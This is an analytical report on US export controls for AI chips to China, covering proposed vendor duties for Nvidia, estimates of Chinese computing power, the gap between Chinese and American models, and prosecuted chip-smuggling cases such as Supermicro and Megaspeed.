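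The same letter raises the possibility that a vendor could weaken the government's investigation as well as its own. It cites press reports that Commerce transferred its inquiry into Megaspeed to the Justice Department, and that the inquiry changed after Nvidia's representatives were in touch with Commerce officials. The letter asks the administration to preserve records of a reported call between Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler about Singapore's reported detention of a Megaspeed executive. None of this proves that Nvidia asked anyone to drop the case, and a company may have legitimate reasons to call its regulator. But a vendor would find it hard to be both a customer's supplier and the government's informant.

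Nvidia is already investigating its own compliance with export controls. Huang resigned in November after reports about his relationship with the former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him a little over a week later. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by Huang, and that he told Nvidia to continue its "thorough internal investigation." The company's new chief compliance officer will report to Huang as well as to the board, according to *Nvidia's compliance changes came too late, interview guest says* (EconoTimes, 2026). An internal investigation can find a lot, but outsiders have little reason to trust one that clears the chief executive its investigators report to.

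These critics want Nvidia to keep the duties it already has, but they want somebody else to check whether it has done its due diligence. Banks and Warren wrote in March that this due diligence "cannot be waived or outsourced".

Supporters of a vendor duty mostly agree that vendors have a financial motive to ignore smuggling. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes David Sacks, speaking as White House AI czar, as saying that companies "turn a blind eye" to smuggling because "it's profitable". This helps explain why a vendor might not act without a legal duty, but the same motive gives it a reason to carry out a legal duty badly. A better reply is to leave the vendor little to decide. Software can record that a server in Johor failed its location check, regardless of the sales department's opinion of the customer, and BIS could require the vendor to report every failure.

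This conflicts with the Fund's answer to privacy worries, which is that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The vendor could then be the one deciding what counts as credible, a decision Nvidia's critics do not want it to make. The June 2026 text is closer to the critics' position because it would let BIS keep its own record of where each covered chip is and who uses it. BIS would then rely less on the vendor's honesty, but foreign customers may like that arrangement less.

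### What the critics want instead

The least controversial alternative is more money for BIS, which some opponents of the Chip Security Act also want. DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, argues that Congress should expand the agency's budget and staff instead of making companies track chips. Vendors would have their own reasons to welcome this, because S&P Global (2026) reported in April that staffing shortages in export control had added to worries about the competitiveness of American chipmakers.

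More agents would help, but they would still answer to political appointees. In July, Warren used a statutory power to demand Commerce's information on its "failure to enforce" the chip controls, in the words of the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Invokes Power Under Statute* (2026). CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* (2026) reports that critics have since asked whether Lutnick's friendship with Huang and his ties to Chinese companies contributed to weak oversight. Lutnick is due to testify on December 17, according to PBS News' *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang’s Senate testimony* (2026). The government also collects a 25% tariff on H200s bound for China, so it has a financial interest in those sales. Supporters of a vendor duty can fairly reply that moving the job from Nvidia to Commerce does not remove the conflict of interest.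 Separate records from the vendor and the government would at least make it harder for either to hide a problem.

Independent auditors would avoid some of this, depending on who hires them. An auditor that Nvidia chooses and pays will want Nvidia's business next year. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales reduces this problem for testing laboratories by forbidding any financial stake beyond the fee, though the applicant can still choose the laboratory. BIS could go further by assigning the auditor and billing the vendor. Supporters of the Chip Security Act need not oppose this, because the act already allows for audits.

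Another remedy is to give Congress more control over licenses. The AI Overwatch Act, as Banks and Warren introduced it in April, would ban exports of the strongest chips to China and give Congress 30 days' notice of licenses for other chips. The industry has resisted this kind of intervention too. In September 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025) wrote to congressional leaders of its "serious concerns" about the GAIN AI Act, a proposal to give American buyers priority over foreign ones. Congressional review could stop an administration from approving a bad sale, but it wouldn't stop a buyer who never applies for a license. Supporters of a vendor duty therefore treat review as an addition to tracking, and the December 8 defense bill contains both.

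### The facts in dispute

Some of this disagreement is about whom to trust, and evidence may not settle that. But supporters of a vendor duty, the industry and Nvidia's critics also disagree about five matters of fact and law:

1. Are the controls worth enforcing? The first premise of every enforcement plan is that China gains something important from smuggled chips. Nvidia has said that commercial chip sales pose "no more national security threat" than uncontrolled goods such as jetliners and pickup trucks, according to the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. If that is right, even cheap tracking is a waste of money.
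2. What could a vendor have noticed? Huang says that Nvidia sells to computer makers at the start of a supply chain too complicated to track. McGuire thinks there are significant questions about whether it ignored red flags. The answer affects both how much blame Nvidia deserves and how much a new duty would achieve.
3. Do monitoring and inspection work? Supporters rely on prototypes and on Foster's account, while the industry calls the technology untested. For Nvidia's critics, a method that works is still not enough if Nvidia controls the results.
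4. What does the law permit? Nvidia says it has complied with every export rule. Banks and Warren reply that deliberately avoiding bad news would not protect it. It is also unclear how far Commerce could go in making a vendor monitor a customer's chips or cut the customer off.
5. Who pays? The Semiconductor Industry Association calls the proposed features costly but gives no figure in its statement. A larger BIS would cost taxpayers money. A vendor duty would fall on Nvidia at first, and then perhaps on its customers, most of whom have never smuggled anything.

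## Whether denying chips to China achieves its purpose

Tracking chips is worthwhile only if keeping them out of China is useful. The controls are meant to reduce China's computing power by limiting its supply of American chips. Its developers would then build fewer frontier models or build them later, leaving its military and intelligence services with weaker AI. There is good evidence for the effect on computing power, mixed evidence for the effect on models, and little evidence for the effect on military use.

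### How much computing power China has

Analysts measure a country's stock of AI chips in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. Shortly after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case in March 2026, the newsletter ChinaTalk added up every source it could find. Its article *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the total at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

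| Source of computing power | H100-equivalents | 90% range | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from Nvidia and AMD | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Sales figures for each chip model |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | Simulation based on press reports and court cases |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | Shipments by Huawei and about ten smaller companies |
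| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | Simulation based on known data centers and tenders |

A second ChinaTalk article worked backward from the computing that Chinese companies would need to train and run their models and reached almost the same total. Its author admitted that both articles might be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

The world's stock was about 20 million H100-equivalents, so China had access to roughly 14% of it. The research group Epoch AI gets lower figures because it counts different things. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled and rented chips, and that this share had been falling. Google alone owned about 25%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a later estimate, based on customs records, that about 10%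 of the computing power added since 2022 is in China, including Chinese-made chips, and 72% is in the United States. The United States is far ahead on all of these counts.

China is further behind in the size of its largest data centers, which matters because a training run needs many chips working closely together. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, which relies on satellite images and company disclosures. That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

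These comparisons are less reliable for running models than for training them. ChinaTalk counts the 1.5 million H20s that China bought legally as 224,000 H100-equivalents, but the same chips equal nearly 1.8 million H100s by memory bandwidth.

The largest item in the table is also the hardest to estimate. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese developers can use rented chips for large training runs, because sending data over such a long distance causes delays. That seems wrong, because the chips in a training run have to be close to each other but can be far from the people who start it.

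### What China can make for itself

If Chinese companies could easily replace Nvidia's chips, the controls would cost Nvidia sales and achieve little else. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese supplier, made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million from Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its 2026 output would be 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Epoch based its Huawei estimate on how many chips the company could equip with memory from each of its sources, and the total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship.

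High-bandwidth memory is the bottleneck. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks of it before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects them to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million chips, only about 240,000 will have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, while half will use a slower kind. If Huawei has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Huawei's foundry, SMIC, also lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does.

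Some supporters of the controls overstate how far Huawei is behind Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations says that even a hundredfold increase in production by 2027 would not bring Huawei to half of Nvidia's output. On Epoch's figures, a thirteenfold increase would bring Huawei to half of what Nvidia is making in 2026, though Epoch doesn't expect an increase anywhere near that large.

Critics of the controls point to market shares. The market research firm IDC estimated that Chinese suppliers had about 41% of China's market for AI accelerator servers in 2025 and Nvidia about 55%. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said the company's share was 95% before the controls. The two Nvidia figures are often cited together as evidence of a decline, but they come from different sources and may not measure the same thing.

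The drop in Nvidia's share of the Chinese market is real, though, and it is probably larger when measured in computing power. Huawei overtook Nvidia in the year to April 2026 as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's survey of chip owners. But market share doesn't show whether buyers are getting enough chips. Nvidia lost share partly because Washington stopped it from selling the H20 for several months of 2025. Much of the domestic supply also contained foreign parts. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip that year, found processors made by TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix.

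Huawei's software is a further handicap. DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, also reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model and that DeepSeek still ran its existing models mostly on Western hardware.

Newer evidence points the other way. The AI platform Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Meituan, a food delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* tries to test. If those chips were Ascend 910Cs, the cluster would be equivalent to about 38,000 H100s, enough to train a serious model but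 small by American standards. Huawei's new 950DT may also match Nvidia's B300 in memory bandwidth per dollar, if Epoch's guess at its price is right.

The controls may be helping Huawei improve. Chinese developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults in the chips' software, which Huawei can then fix, much as Nvidia improved its own software by working with American developers. This is the best argument for selling China more American chips. The Institute for Progress replies that Beijing will create demand for Huawei's chips whatever Washington does, and that Huawei cannot make enough chips to meet that demand. Beijing's behavior since 2025 supports the first claim.

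### What Washington has licensed, and what arrived

On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records that are normally confidential. They show that BIS approved the export of 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 through May 2026, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Companies had asked to send 3.4 million.

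The approvals covered Nvidia's H200, which counts as one H100-equivalent, and AMD's MI325X, which counts as somewhat more. In six months, Washington therefore agreed to let China buy at least 880,000 H100-equivalents, as much as Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in all of 2026. This is also a third more than the median estimate of what smugglers supplied to China in the two years through 2025, which Epoch's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts at 660,000, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

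But few of the approved chips arrived. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) reports that the records label the entries "Approved, not shipped". BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the committee in July that there had been "very few" shipments. AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, says that several large Chinese internet companies later got about 10,000 H200s each. Even ten such companies would have only about 100,000 in total. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

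Beijing had similarly restricted imports of the H20 after Washington lifted its own restriction on the chip in July 2025. Turning away American chips looks odd for a country short of computing power, and critics of the controls can fairly ask how badly China needs them. The most likely explanation is that Beijing wants Chinese companies to buy domestic chips so that the United States can't cut them off later, while the companies want the best chips they can get now.

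Prices for smuggled servers suggest that China's shortage of AI chips is real. Epoch notes that these servers can sell there for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and buyers would probably not pay that much for an illegal machine with no warranty if a good substitute were available.

### How far Chinese models trail

Chinese developers say they are short of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem had always been the embargo on advanced chips, not money. DeepSeek wrote in its December 2025 technical report on V3.2 that the model had less knowledge of the world than the leading closed models because DeepSeek had used less computing power to train it. Developers have some incentive to blame a shortage, since it excuses a weaker model, but DeepSeek's explanation is technically plausible. Huawei has the opposite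 incentive, and one of its executives said in 2025 that Chinese chip firms had largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*.

The resulting gap in capability is much smaller than the gap in chips. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and uses it to measure how long Chinese models take to match each American advance. Since 2023 they have taken seven months on average, with a range of four to 14.

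In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which seemed to narrow the gap between Chinese and American models further. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it above Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and behind only the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that K3 had overturned the accepted view that China was six to eight months behind.

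British and American government institutes found a wider gap that month when they tested K3's hacking ability, including how well it could turn a known software flaw into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). A model can do well on general benchmarks and still be weak at a long, difficult task like this.

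Moonshot closed part of that lead within months. On December 8, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that K3's successor, released in October, matched Anthropic's June model on three simulated networks that the British institute uses to test hacking, a lag of about four months. In July the institute had estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed closed ones by four to seven months on such tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. On Epoch AI's general index, open-weight models have also lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Both figures compare open models with closed ones, not China with the United States, though the best open models are now Chinese.

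*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in the state-owned China Daily, puts the gap at about 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage like this is hard to interpret because 3% could represent a year's work on a test that most good models nearly pass, but only a few weeks' work on a harder one.

The seven-month lag is shorter than the difference in computing power would suggest. Suppose that better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by two-thirds every year. A country with one-seventh of its rival's computing power would then reach that level about 21 months later, or about 13 months later if its own computing power also doubled each year. This estimate is crude, because a country's total computing power does not determine the size of its largest training run. But it suggests that Chinese developers are making up for part of the shortage in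 other ways.

One of those ways is to get more from each chip, as Osmonbekov (2026) describes in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*. The other is distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of doing this with American models, though analysts told Osmonbekov that it was not the only explanation for their progress. Deccan Chronicle's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), another Reuters story, warns that distillation could undercut the chip controls. Distillation lets a developer copy some of what a rival's model learned through a great deal of computing, but only after the rival has released that model, so if China depends on it, China can follow closely but cannot take the lead.

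The chip shortage may limit Chinese firms' sales more than the quality of their best models. A developer can put most of its chips into one training run and still not have enough to serve millions of customers. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Low prices in China explain some of that difference, so it is only weak evidence of a shortage. According to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, CNBC reported in late November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and limits on distillation could together widen the gap in model performance through 2027.

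### Military use

Little public evidence shows whether the controls weaken China's military. Two Republican chairmen said in an April statement, after a classified briefing, that the controls had "strengthened America's advantage" in AI (House Intelligence Committee, 2026). They may have seen good evidence, but they published none of it. Their statement also covers controls on chipmaking equipment, which may have done more than the controls on chips.

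Licensing records show that Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD received approvals for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. All four are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to such companies. However, the records show approvals, not shipments, and Inquisitr reports that the Pentagon added some buyers to the list only after BIS had cleared their licenses. These companies also run shopping sites, messaging apps and car factories, so being on the list does not show that the army will use their chips, though it makes it harder for BIS to be sure that the army won't.

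A military needs far fewer chips to use a model than a developer needs to build one. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Stored at four bits each, they take up about 1.4 terabytes, which fits in the memory of two eight-chip H200 servers. Export controls will not keep 16 chips from the Chinese army, and Moonshot has since published the weights of K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. The controls can still delay Chinese developers' models and limit large-scale uses such as analyzing thousands of hours of surveillance video a day.

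### Why the effect is hard to measure

The effect of the controls is hard to measure because no one knows how many chips China would have bought without them. The fall in China's share of the world's computing power suggests that they had some effect, but the share would probably have fallen somewhat anyway because American companies were spending enormous sums on data centers in those years. The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before October 2022, so not every Huawei chip is a response to the controls. Developers also rarely disclose all the hardware they use, especially if some of it is smuggled.

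The effects also take years to appear. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could sell to China legally until October 2023, and Huawei was still using up its stock of foreign memory in 2026. A good Chinese model released in 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how well the 2025 rules worked.

Even so, the controls have very probably left China with much less computing power than it would have bought, and have probably set its developers back by months, though not years. Better enforcement against smuggling would have a smaller effect. By ChinaTalk's figures, if no chips had been smuggled, China would have had about 2.4 million H100-equivalents instead of 2.8 million, including more than a million rented abroad. If all the chips that BIS had licensed by May 2026 had arrived, they would have replaced the smuggled ones almost twice over.

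## How restricted chips reached China and who could have noticed

ChinaTalk's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a sixth of China's AI computing power. Federal prosecutors have described in court how some of these chips reached China and what the sellers noticed or missed. The cases can be used to test whether requiring vendors to help enforce the controls would have made a difference, but they include only schemes that investigators found.

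### The prosecutions

According to the *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026), prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations of chip smuggling under the Trump administration by mid-November 2026. These are very probably the six cases below, which had 16 individual defendants and one company at that point. On December 8, prosecutors added another person to the Supermicro case.

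Alan Hao Hsu, his company Hao Global and the broker Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun have pleaded guilty. The claims below about the other defendants are prosecutors' allegations.

| Case and date announced | Goods | Transit countries | Charges and status |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions, Los Angeles, August 2025 | Chips worth tens of millions of dollars, in at least 21 shipments | Singapore, Malaysia | Two people charged with export control violations |
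| Janford Realtor, Tampa, November 2025 | 400 A100s exported; ten H100 supercomputers and 50 H200s stopped | Malaysia, Thailand | Four people charged with export control violations and smuggling, two of them also with money laundering |
| Hao Global, Houston, December 2025 | At least $160 million of H100s and H200s, exported or attempted | Not specified; some chips went to Hong Kong | Hsu and Hao Global pleaded guilty in October 2025; two other people charged with conspiracy |
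| Supermicro, New York, March 2026 | $2.5 billion of servers sold to a front company, at least $510 million of them diverted | Taiwan and elsewhere in Southeast Asia | Three conspiracy counts; Sun pleaded guilty, one defendant pleaded not guilty and two are at large |
| Thai orders, Atlanta, March 2026 | 1,250 servers ordered, none delivered | Thailand (planned) | Three people charged with conspiracy |
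| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles, October 2026 | More than $300 million of servers | Malaysia, Singapore | One person charged with export conspiracy, smuggling and money laundering conspiracy |

Except in the Supermicro case, the last column gives each defendant's legal status when prosecutors announced the charges, which has since changed for some. By December 1, 2026, the five prosecutions reviewed in EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) had produced guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

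In four of the six cases, prosecutors say a small American company shipped the chips out of the country itself. ALX Solutions opened shortly after BIS began requiring licenses for these chips. It sent goods to freight forwarders in Singapore and Malaysia but was paid by companies in Hong Kong and China instead, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint* (2025). Janford Realtor never took part in a real estate deal. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) describes it as a front that bought Nvidia chips, and the group behind it received more than $3.89 million from China.

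Either company would have struggled to pass the customer checks that BIS recommended in May 2025. But those checks work only if the seller is honest, and one of the Tampa defendants allegedly supplied the chips through his own electronics company in Alabama.

Hsu and Hao Global have admitted to smuggling. They falsified shipping paperwork and received more than $50 million from China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Prosecutors also charged two other men in a related scheme. One of them allegedly had workers in American warehouses replace Nvidia's labels with those of a made-up brand. His associates had obtained the chips through buyers who falsely said the goods were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license.

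The most recent of the four cases is also the largest. An FBI official said that Greg Lui, the owner of EarthMade Computer, allegedly sold American technology worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the Chinese government itself (U.S. Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer*, 2026). EarthMade received more than $176 million in ten months from two shipping companies in Malaysia, according to Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026). Those payments could have raised suspicion, because shipping companies rarely need that many AI servers for themselves.

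Nvidia would have had little chance of noticing any of this from its sales records. A domestic sale needs no export license, and the chips probably passed through at least one other buyer before reaching these companies. Banks could see the payments from abroad, but Nvidia could not.

BIS has since made this kind of smuggling harder without involving vendors. Its November 2026 rule requires a license for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand. Four of the six cases involved at least one of those countries. Before the rule, smugglers could name a Malaysian customer and ship the chips openly. Now they also have to hide what is in the box, as ALX allegedly did with a shipment in December 2024.

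### An order that Nvidia helped to stop

The Atlanta case is the best evidence that customer checks can work. In October 2023 Tommy Shad English, who said he was acting for a company in Thailand, ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Six hundred of the servers contained controlled chips, and English signed a certificate that none were going to China. The seller was probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

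In January 2024, after paying more than $20 million, English asked the seller to add two associates to an email thread about its compliance review. The seller replied that one associate's company was based in China and that it was "odd" nobody from the Thai company was on the thread. The chipmaker then did its own review and could not verify the Thai buyer. According to CRN, the chipmaker's suspicions led the seller to put the order on hold and refund the money.

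Nvidia told CRN that the complaint showed "our due diligence process works well". That is fair for this order. The case also weakens the argument that Nvidia's supply chain is too complicated for it to follow, because Nvidia investigated a buyer that was dealing with a server maker and not with Nvidia. *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse* (Dent, 2026) reports that US officials have nonetheless pointed out gaps in the company's due diligence.

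After the order failed, English allegedly went back to the same seller in April 2024 and ordered another 500 servers for a different Thai company, but that deal also failed. According to CRN, BIS had learned of the scheme from an anonymous email. Prosecutors did not charge the three men until March 2026. Refusing an order does little to deter smugglers if they can try again. If the seller or Nvidia had been required to report the first failed order, BIS could have had the names and the record of a $20 million payment in February 2024.

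### The Supermicro case

The largest case involves people at Supermicro, one of Nvidia's main partners. In March 2026 prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and director of the company, along with Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, who managed its Taiwan office, and Sun. They allegedly had a company in Southeast Asia order Nvidia servers as if for its own use. Supermicro shipped the machines through Taiwan to the buyer, which allegedly sent them to China in unmarked boxes.

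The buyer spent about $2.5 billion between 2024 and 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Scannell reported for CNN that this was the amount diverted. But prosecutors quantified only part of the diversion, at least $510 million of servers that went to China between late April and mid-May 2025.

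Supermicro's compliance staff held up shipments and began audits as the buyer's orders grew, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Chang also allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases that made it look as if the buyer had enough data center space for the servers.

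In August 2025 the compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, EconoTimes reports. Prosecutors say the inspectors were shown replicas and that the real machines were already in China. According to the indictment, one auditor was absent from the inspection and was staying with a buyer.

The compliance team was right to ask about data center space. EarthMade allegedly paid about $7.6 million for 27 servers, roughly $280,000 each. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy nearly 9,000 servers, with about 71,000 chips if each holds eight. Running them all would take about 100 megawatts. A data center that large is hard to invent, even if its lease is easy to forge, so a call to the landlord or the power company might have exposed the lie.

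The buyer was keeping the servers in a warehouse, which was also suspicious. A company that has spent around $600 million on 2,107 AI servers normally wants to plug them in quickly, since newer chips will soon make them less valuable.

The charges don't indicate that Nvidia knew where these servers went. But if Nvidia vetted this buyer as it had vetted the Thai company, it would have had the buyer's name on file and some idea of how much the buyer was ordering.

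AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reported in October that Sun had pleaded guilty to four counts. His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang is still at large. Supermicro is not a defendant. Its chief executive said the company had been deceived, and its independent directors opened an investigation. In Taiwan, Keelung prosecutors indicted nine people in August over 130 servers with Nvidia's newer B300 chips, and 74 of the servers allegedly reached China.

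### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company that had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia's chips since June 2024, came under Commerce Department investigation that same year, after the department's monitoring for chip diversion turned up suspicious activity. Supermicro's compliance team also put a hold on Megaspeed around late February 2025, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Liaw then asked Sun to order more than 1,000 Nvidia servers through a Japanese company and told him by text that the real buyer was Megaspeed.

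In May 2025 Commerce investigators asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. That month Jensen Huang said publicly that there was no evidence of diversion. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. Commerce paused its own inquiry at the Justice Department's request, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026).

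The government took another 17 months to bar other companies from selling to Megaspeed. BIS put it and six affiliates on the Entity List on November 23, 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *US blacklists Megaspeed*). Megaspeed already knew about the inquiry because BIS had interviewed its chief executive, so the delay was not needed to avoid alerting the company, which is sometimes a good reason for investigators to wait. Nvidia's own list did not bind other sellers, and a month after Nvidia's decision, Liaw was allegedly urging a Chinese businessman, Shuwei "Sam" Shao, to order 256 servers quickly.

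Prosecutors charged Shao on December 8, along with Liaw and Chang. They allege that he paid for servers on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers, arranged their shipment to China, and used his own companies to hide who the buyers were. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems, according to AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Shao remains at large. Neither Megaspeed nor Nvidia is a defendant, and Megaspeed has called itself a "legitimate and lawful business".

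Congress took up the case in November 2026, when senior House Democrats asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to provide, by December 1, records showing whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). At the Senate hearing on December 3, Tim Scott said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all relevant documents, according to Hendrix's transcript. CBS News' *House lawmakers release Jensen Huang transcript from interview with Nvidia CEO* (2026) reports that on December 4 House members released a transcript of their own interview with Huang and were not satisfied with his answers.

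Huang told lawmakers that Nvidia had not found evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. A company can stop selling to a customer on suspicion alone, so his statement is consistent with the no-sell listing. But about 18 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, Nvidia still could not say whether the chips were where they should be.

Critics ask why Nvidia did not act sooner. Nvidia listed Megaspeed within weeks of the government's request for records, which is fairly quick, but Supermicro's compliance staff had acted more than three months earlier, apparently without waiting for a government request.

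Nvidia had to decide whether to investigate and drop a very large customer.

### How much smuggling the cases explain

The court cases account for only a small part of the smuggling that researchers estimate. Epoch AI's median estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents and ChinaTalk's is 452,000, both with wide ranges.

*Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) adds up the amounts in four of the prosecutions to about $974 million. That total includes $510 million for the Supermicro case and, for Janford, the payments from China instead of the value of the chips. At about $35,000 a chip, based on EarthMade's price per server, $974 million buys about 28,000 chips, or 4% of Epoch's median estimate and 6% of ChinaTalk's.

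Even if everything the Supermicro buyer purchased went to China, the four cases would cover only about 84,000 chips, or 13% of Epoch's median and 19% of ChinaTalk's. These shares are rough, partly because some of the servers held B200s, each equivalent to more than two H100s.

Either investigators have found only a small part of the smuggling, or the medians are too high. The first seems more likely, because cases take a long time to reach court. The Atlanta defendants placed their first order more than two years before prosecutors charged them, so charges over 2025 shipments may not appear until 2027 or later. New cases are also an imperfect check on ChinaTalk's estimate, which is already based partly on court cases.

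Megaspeed matters more to the total than any of the cases so far. At $35,000 a chip, its purchases would come to about 137,000 chips, a fifth of Epoch's median estimate. These purchases don't prove smuggling, because until November 2026 a cloud company in Singapore could usually rent chips to Chinese customers legally. The true total may be nearer the low end of the estimates if most of Megaspeed's chips are still in its data centers. But if most went to China, Megaspeed alone supplied more chips than were involved in all the prosecuted cases combined.

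### Which duties would have caught each case

The proposals for vendors include better customer checks, reports to BIS, location checks and audits of the buyer's site. The table shows how they would apply to each case, on the assumption that location checks work even when the chip's owner doesn't want them to. Whether they do is a separate technical question.

| Case | What Nvidia apparently knew | What its own records could have shown | Duty most likely to have caught it |
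|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | No sign that it knew | Very little, because ALX was the exporter | Location checks in every chip, including those sold in the United States |
| Janford Realtor | No sign that it knew | Very little, because another defendant supplied the chips | Location checks, if they can run on chips as old as the A100 |
| Hao Global | No sign that it knew | Very little, because the buyers gave false customers | Location checks in every chip |
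| EarthMade Computer | No sign that it knew | Possibly that a small reseller was buying unusually many servers | Location checks, or reports on each reseller's total purchases |
| Thai orders | That it could not verify the buyer | Enough to stop the order, which Nvidia helped to do | Existing customer checks; a duty to report would also have alerted BIS |
| Supermicro | No sign that it knew | The buyer's name and order sizes, if Nvidia vetted it | An independent check on the buyer's data center, then location checks |
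| Megaspeed | That the government was asking questions, by May 2025 | Purchases that would need close to 200 megawatts to run | Location checks, if the chips left Megaspeed's sites |

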